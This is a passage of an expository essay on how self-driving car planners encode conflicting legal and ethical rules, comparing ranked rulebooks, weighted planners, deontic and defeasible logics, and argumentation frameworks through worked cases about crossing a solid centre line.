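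Programmers could reduce the first problem by giving harm two ranks. Harm above the threshold would outrank traffic law, and harm below it would rank under the law, where the planner could weigh it against delay and comfort. A risk to the cyclist below the threshold would still count, but it would not justify constantly driving over a solid line. Geisslinger's planner also combines a limit on acceptable risk with weights, but it does not give the traffic code its own rank.

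Planning with strict priorities also takes time. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) point out that solving for the levels one at a time requires several optimisations each time the car replans. Their planner, from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, replans ten times a second. It sorts rules into safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, then solves for all four levels at once, giving them very different weights. They acknowledge that a large enough gain at a lower level can outweigh a violation at a higher one.

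The planner's penalties grow with the square of the violation, so small violations add very little. If safety had a weight of 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.01 would add a penalty of only 0.1, while a comfort violation of 1 would add 1, so the planner would accept the safety violation to avoid the comfort violation. In 150 scenarios based on recorded traffic, the planner followed the safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the recorded human drivers, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower.

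*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) keeps the strict order and accepts an approximate answer instead. The algorithm discards groups of policies that cannot be the best, one level of priority at a time. Whenever it runs out of time, it returns the best policy found so far and a limit on how far that policy could be from the best one. The method requires knowing in advance how quickly risk can change as the policy changes, which may be difficult on a busy street.

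### Reasons, permissions and powers

A rulebook expresses legal and ethical demands in one language but doesn't justify their order. A rulebook that ranked staying in the lane above a pedestrian's life would still meet the definition of a rulebook. Real cars may also have priorities that are hard to defend. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

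Censi and colleagues consider every priority debatable except human safety, which they put at the top. They think public regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, because "it should not be up to engineers". NuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, and the company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Comparing every pair of 200 rules would require 19,900 decisions. Sorting the rules into a dozen ranked groups would reduce this to 66 comparisons between groups, plus the work of assigning each rule to a group. The manufacturer would decide any priorities that the public debate left open.

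The format helps investigators see which rule the car broke and which higher-ranked rule it followed instead, and the planner from Torc Robotics records how far it relaxed each rule every time it replans. But a low rank can mean either that a law matters little or that the company disagrees with it. If a developer ranks the rule against crossing a solid line below the rule against delay, the car will pass the van in Case C, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether the law allows this. The rulebook would need separate labels for what the law requires and what the developer thinks it ought to require.

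Permissions fit the format poorly because nobody can violate them. If the traffic code lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, a driver breaks no rule by waiting or by passing. Programmers can write the permission into the line rule as an exception, but then a permitted crossing scores 0, the same as never crossing. The lane-keeping rule in Motional's rulebook instead counts every crossing as a violation, even a legal one.

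Legal powers raise a similar problem. A police officer who waves a car across a solid line changes what the driver must do. A rulebook can contain a high-ranking rule to follow police signals, but the scoring function has to determine whether the person waving is an officer and whether the order is within the officer's authority. In Germany, a technical supervisor's approval can also change what a car may do behind a stopped van. Programmers have to work out these legal effects inside the scoring functions, and the ranking of rules doesn't help them do it.

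## Logics for conflicting legal and moral duties

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can state the permissions that a rulebook cannot. It adds two operators to ordinary logic, O for "ought" and P for "may". If p stands for "the car stops", Op means that the car ought to stop, O¬p means that it ought not to, and Pp means that it may. Pp is equivalent to ¬O¬p, which means that the car has no obligation not to stop.

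The standard version of the logic also assumes that whatever is obligatory is permissible (Op → Pp, known as axiom D). Since Pp means ¬O¬p, this axiom rules out a driver having both a duty to stop and a duty not to.

### The stop sign at the military base

Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, returns to her example of a stop sign at a military base where stopping is illegal. Standard deontic logic cannot describe the driver's position. The obvious repair is to drop axiom D, but the remaining principles then lead to an absurd result:

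1. Op. The stop-sign law requires the driver to stop.
2. O¬p. The other law requires her not to stop.
3. O(p ∧ ¬p). If she has two obligations, she has an obligation to do both things.
4. (p ∧ ¬p) → q. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything.
5. O(p ∧ ¬p) → Oq. If one thing implies another, an obligation to do the first brings an obligation to do the second.
6. Oq. This follows from steps 3 and 5.

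Here q can be anything, such as driving through the gates of the base, so two badly coordinated laws would oblige the driver to do everything. Logicians call this result deontic explosion.

### Tolerating, defeating or rewriting a rule

Some logics block step 4 by letting a statement be both true and false, so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. They also tend to lose useful inferences. In Wright's example, a man ought either to fight in a war or to perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. In most of these logics, it does not follow that he ought to perform alternative service. Similarly, if a car using such a logic must brake or change lanes, and must not change lanes, it could not infer that it must brake.

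Other logics keep the classical truth values and restrict step 3 or step 5. For example, they may combine two obligations only if it is possible to fulfil both. This prevents the explosion, but the driver still has a duty to stop and a duty not to stop.

Wright sees this as the problem with both remedies. She follows Kant in requiring enforceable law to be consistent, so she wants a logic that can describe the conflict and also require a decision.

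Defeasible rules come closer to this. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it, so new information can remove a conclusion. A program might conclude that a car must wait at a red light, then withdraw that conclusion when it detects a police officer waving the car on. At the military base, one rule requires the driver to stop, another forbids it, and neither is stronger. The program therefore finds two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which she must stop and one in which she must not. A cautious program accepts only what both sets share, that there is a sign and a base, so it gives no instruction. Wright wants a "credulous" program, which must adopt exactly one set.

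Belief revision resolves conflicts by changing the rules themselves. The legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and two colleagues set out operations for adding, removing and revising statements while keeping the set consistent. An authority could use these operations to rewrite the stop-sign law as "stop at stop signs, except in front of military bases". In *Rightful Machines*, Wright leans towards this approach because it makes the exceptions explicit. A defeasible system, by contrast, may keep two conflicting rules indefinitely and store the priority between them elsewhere.

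Her paper on deontic logic gets much of the same openness from defeasible rules. It uses answer set programming, which lists the consistent sets of conclusions that a program supports, and it attaches a label to each rule that shows when the rule has given way. Applied to the stop sign, her method yields three sets:

| Conclusion | Rule that gives way |
|---|---|
| The driver must stop | Ban on stopping at bases |
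| The driver must not stop | Stop-sign rule |
| None | Both |

Wright also requires every set to contain a ruling, which eliminates the last row. Once a court or legislature has chosen between the other two, programmers can write the exception into the losing rule. Until then, the program requires a choice between them but doesn't determine which. A driverless car at the base could contact its remote staff for an answer, but it might have to stop while it waits.

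### Cases A and C as defeasible rules

Three rules are enough to separate Case A from Case C:

| Rule | Label | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line rule | Legal | There is a solid centre line | The car must not cross it |
| Rescue rule | Legal and ethical | Crossing is the only way to avoid hitting someone, and the oncoming lane is clear | The car must cross |
| Delay rule | Ethical | A stopped vehicle blocks the lane, and the oncoming lane is clear | The car should cross |

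Suppose the rescue rule defeats the line rule, and the line rule defeats the delay rule. In Case A, the car crosses the line. Its log would record that the line rule applied but the rescue rule defeated it, because a pedestrian was 12 metres ahead, the car needed 14 metres to stop and the oncoming lane was clear. In Case C, the car waits, and its log would record that the line rule defeated the delay rule. A legislature could use a year of entries like the one from Case C to see how often the ban had held up traffic when the road was clear.

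Now suppose the car enters a country that lets drivers cross a solid line to pass an obstruction. Programmers add a legal permission that defeats the line rule when a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. No rule then conflicts with the delay rule, so the car passes the van. Waiting would still be lawful, because the new rule only permits passing. The drawback is that a new defeasible rule can reverse any earlier verdict, whereas refining a rulebook preserves its earlier preferences.

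In Case B, the oncoming lane is occupied, so the rescue rule does not apply and the car brakes in its lane. This result depends on the rule writer's decision to require a clear lane. Someone who thought the car should swerve even if it caused a light scrape would write the rule differently.

### Prima facie duties

The three rules treat legal and ethical duties as the same kind of thing, with different labels and strengths. In *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties*, Kulicki and Trypuz (2019) propose the "Deontic Machine", a model for both moral and legal situations. It combines a many-valued deontic logic with the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 argument that duties such as keeping promises and not harming others are prima facie, meaning that they bind people unless a stronger duty overrides them. *William David Ross's prima facie duties vis-à-vis Ronald Dworkin's principles of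 law* (2025) finds that Dworkin's legal principles conflict in hard cases in a similar way to Ross's duties, which gives some support to using one model for both.

A many-valued deontic logic can give an action a value such as obligatory, forbidden or neutral. It must also give a value to an action that one norm requires and another forbids. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2020) describes three systems that Kulicki and Trypuz introduced in 2016. The pessimistic system treats such an action as forbidden, the optimistic system treats it as obligatory, and the neutral system treats it as neither.

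In Case A, the line rule requires the car to stay in its lane and forbids crossing the line, while the duty of care requires the opposite. The pessimistic system therefore forbids both manoeuvres, the optimistic system requires both, and the neutral system imposes no duty either way, so none of them determines what the car should do. Ross's theory does if the duty to avoid the pedestrian is stronger than the duty to stay in the lane. The car then ought to cross, but the overridden duty still has some force, much as the father who took his mother to the doctor still owed his son an apology.

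But Ross offered no complete ranking of duties. He thought people had to judge which duty was stronger in each case, so programmers who follow him have to supply a ranking that he thought no one could give in advance.

### Arguments that attack one another

*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) describes a version of LeSAC, a system which Yu and Lu developed to help designers of self-driving cars justify their decisions. In this version, an argument is a chain of rules that leads to a conclusion. Each rule that can be overridden rests on a legal or ethical principle, and the principles are ranked. Arguments with incompatible conclusions attack each other, and the system usually compares the principles behind the last overridable rule in each chain.

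In their main example, a dog is in the road, with trees and street lamps alongside. Braking suddenly could endanger the passenger, while hitting a tree would damage only the car. A legal principle that protects citizens' lives ranks highest, so the argument against hard braking wins. The car then swerves because an ethical principle ranks animals' lives above property. The principles do not determine whether it should hit a tree or a lamp, so it follows the manufacturer's preference for sparing public property and hits a tree.

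LeSAC can list the rules and principles behind the swerve, which a planner's total score does not show. Yu and Lu do not require the designer to explain the preference for trees in detail, which hardly matters when a street lamp is at stake. But if the ranked principles left Case B open, the same procedure would let the manufacturer's unexplained preference determine who gets hit.

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, want software to consider the values a norm serves, so that it can recognise when to break the norm. They attach a value to each argument, and one argument's attack on another succeeds only if its value ranks at least as high as the other's. Each "audience" has its own ranking, so different audiences can accept different conclusions from the same arguments.

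In Case C, the result depends on which value supports waiting. An argument based only on safety is weak when the oncoming lane is clear. One based on respect for law still applies, and the car will wait if the audience ranks respect for law above saving time. Before anyone can rank the values, someone has to decide whether obeying the law is valuable in itself or only for what it achieves.

The bachelor's thesis *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) gives an example in which the ranking of values determines which argument an audience accepts. In a tunnel, a drunk driver swerves in front of a self-driving car. Staying on course would kill the car's passenger and the drunk driver, while turning left would kill a motorcyclist. An audience that ranks consequentialism above deontology accepts the argument for turning, and one with the opposite ranking accepts the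 argument against actively killing anyone.

Jeromela later adds an argument that the car should follow the law, which distinguishes murder from failing to save someone. Another argument attacks this one because lawmakers cannot predict every situation. Both arguments count as deontological, so ranking deontology against consequentialism cannot settle how much the law should matter.

### Checking what a car ought to do

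Engineers often check vehicle software with temporal logic, which can state that something always or eventually happens. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Ethics* that this logic cannot express obligations, because a car can violate them. If a car always stays in its lane, it is in its lane now, but a car that always *ought* to stay in its lane may be outside it.

One logic derives the car's obligations from a numerical value assigned to each possible future. An action is optimal unless another action is better whatever other road users do. The car ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

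Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first translated four of the six rules of Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety into this logic and found the other two too vague. One rule says that right of way is given, not taken. In their first version, a car ought to ensure that it does not proceed unless everyone else gives way. If the car is skidding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, the logic obliges it to make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable. They replaced this with an obligation not to proceed without right of way. But "if the car lacks right of way, it does not proceed" is logically equivalent to "the car has right of way or does not proceed", so the new version seems to have the same flaw.

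They also examined Mobileye's position that a car is responsible only for avoiding its own collisions. In their logic, that position allows a car to contribute to a crash between two others, for example by braking repeatedly until one car behind it hits another.

Finally, they wrote a program to check a highway controller from earlier research. The program confirmed that the car could enter the highway, could reach the exit lane within four steps and had at least one possible future without a collision. But because another driver could always hit the car, it had no obligation to avoid a collision even in the next step, unless it had already abandoned its attempt to enter. When they added a second car to the model and gave yielding a high value, the obligation appeared at the point where the cars merge. When they changed the values so that not yielding was also optimal, the obligation disappeared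 and aggressive merging became permissible.

The program checks whether a car has an obligation, not whether the car meets it. This could help engineers find which duties a cost function implies. The logic suits the law less well, because a driver's duty to take reasonable care does not lapse when somebody else might cause a crash. It also cannot describe the stop sign at the base, because no action can guarantee both stopping and not stopping. The car therefore never has both obligations, and the logic has no overridden duty to record.

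### How far logic has reached into planners

In an October 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues describe deontic logic mainly as an early approach. Most of the formal traffic rules they discuss use temporal logic, and engineers build these rules into planners as constraints, costs or filters on manoeuvres. Many systems also have a monitor that checks a planned path and can reject it before the car follows it.

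The framework that lets a car cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle is closer to defeasible rules. It stores exceptions in layers above each rule, so a monitor can distinguish justified breaches from unjustified ones.

Most of this research covers only part of the law, such as highway driving or basic signals, and Manas and colleagues call encoding even one jurisdiction's full traffic code "daunting". Language models could read the legal text directly, but they may invent rules or misread exceptions. Lawyers could instead write the rules in a restricted form of English that software can reliably translate into logic. Someone still has to define vague terms precisely. To define the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance", researchers worked with legal experts and drew on court decisions and a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 25 metres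 at 50 km/h.

### What logic leaves to numbers

Logic handles exceptions, permissions and explanations better than a weighted sum, but it is worse at representing degrees. The rescue rule applies if crossing is "the only way to avoid hitting someone", but a planner has only probabilities, so programmers have to set a threshold, as they do for a constraint. The rule also treats a bruise and a death alike unless programmers add categories of harm, and each new category needs its own priorities. Some temporal logics can measure how far a path is from breaking a rule, but a distance in metres does not measure how serious the breach would be.

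Computing speed is another difficulty. In Wright's method, each rule that can be overridden doubles the number of combinations, so 20 such rules allow more than a million, although a good solver does not need to check them all. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second. It therefore makes sense to work out most exceptions in advance, use the logic to select the rules for the current scene, and use a numerical planner to choose the path.

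These logics also need a source for their priorities. The law supplies some, such as the Dutch priorities that let the general ban on causing danger defeat the line rule in Case A. But these only rank one law against another. The delay rule in Case C is not a law, so they cannot show that the line rule should defeat it. Yu and Lu call their ranking reasonable by "legal and ethical intuition", and Bench-Capon and Modgil let the ranking vary with the audience. A programmer who thought the delay mattered more could reverse the priority in Case C, and the logic would work just as well.
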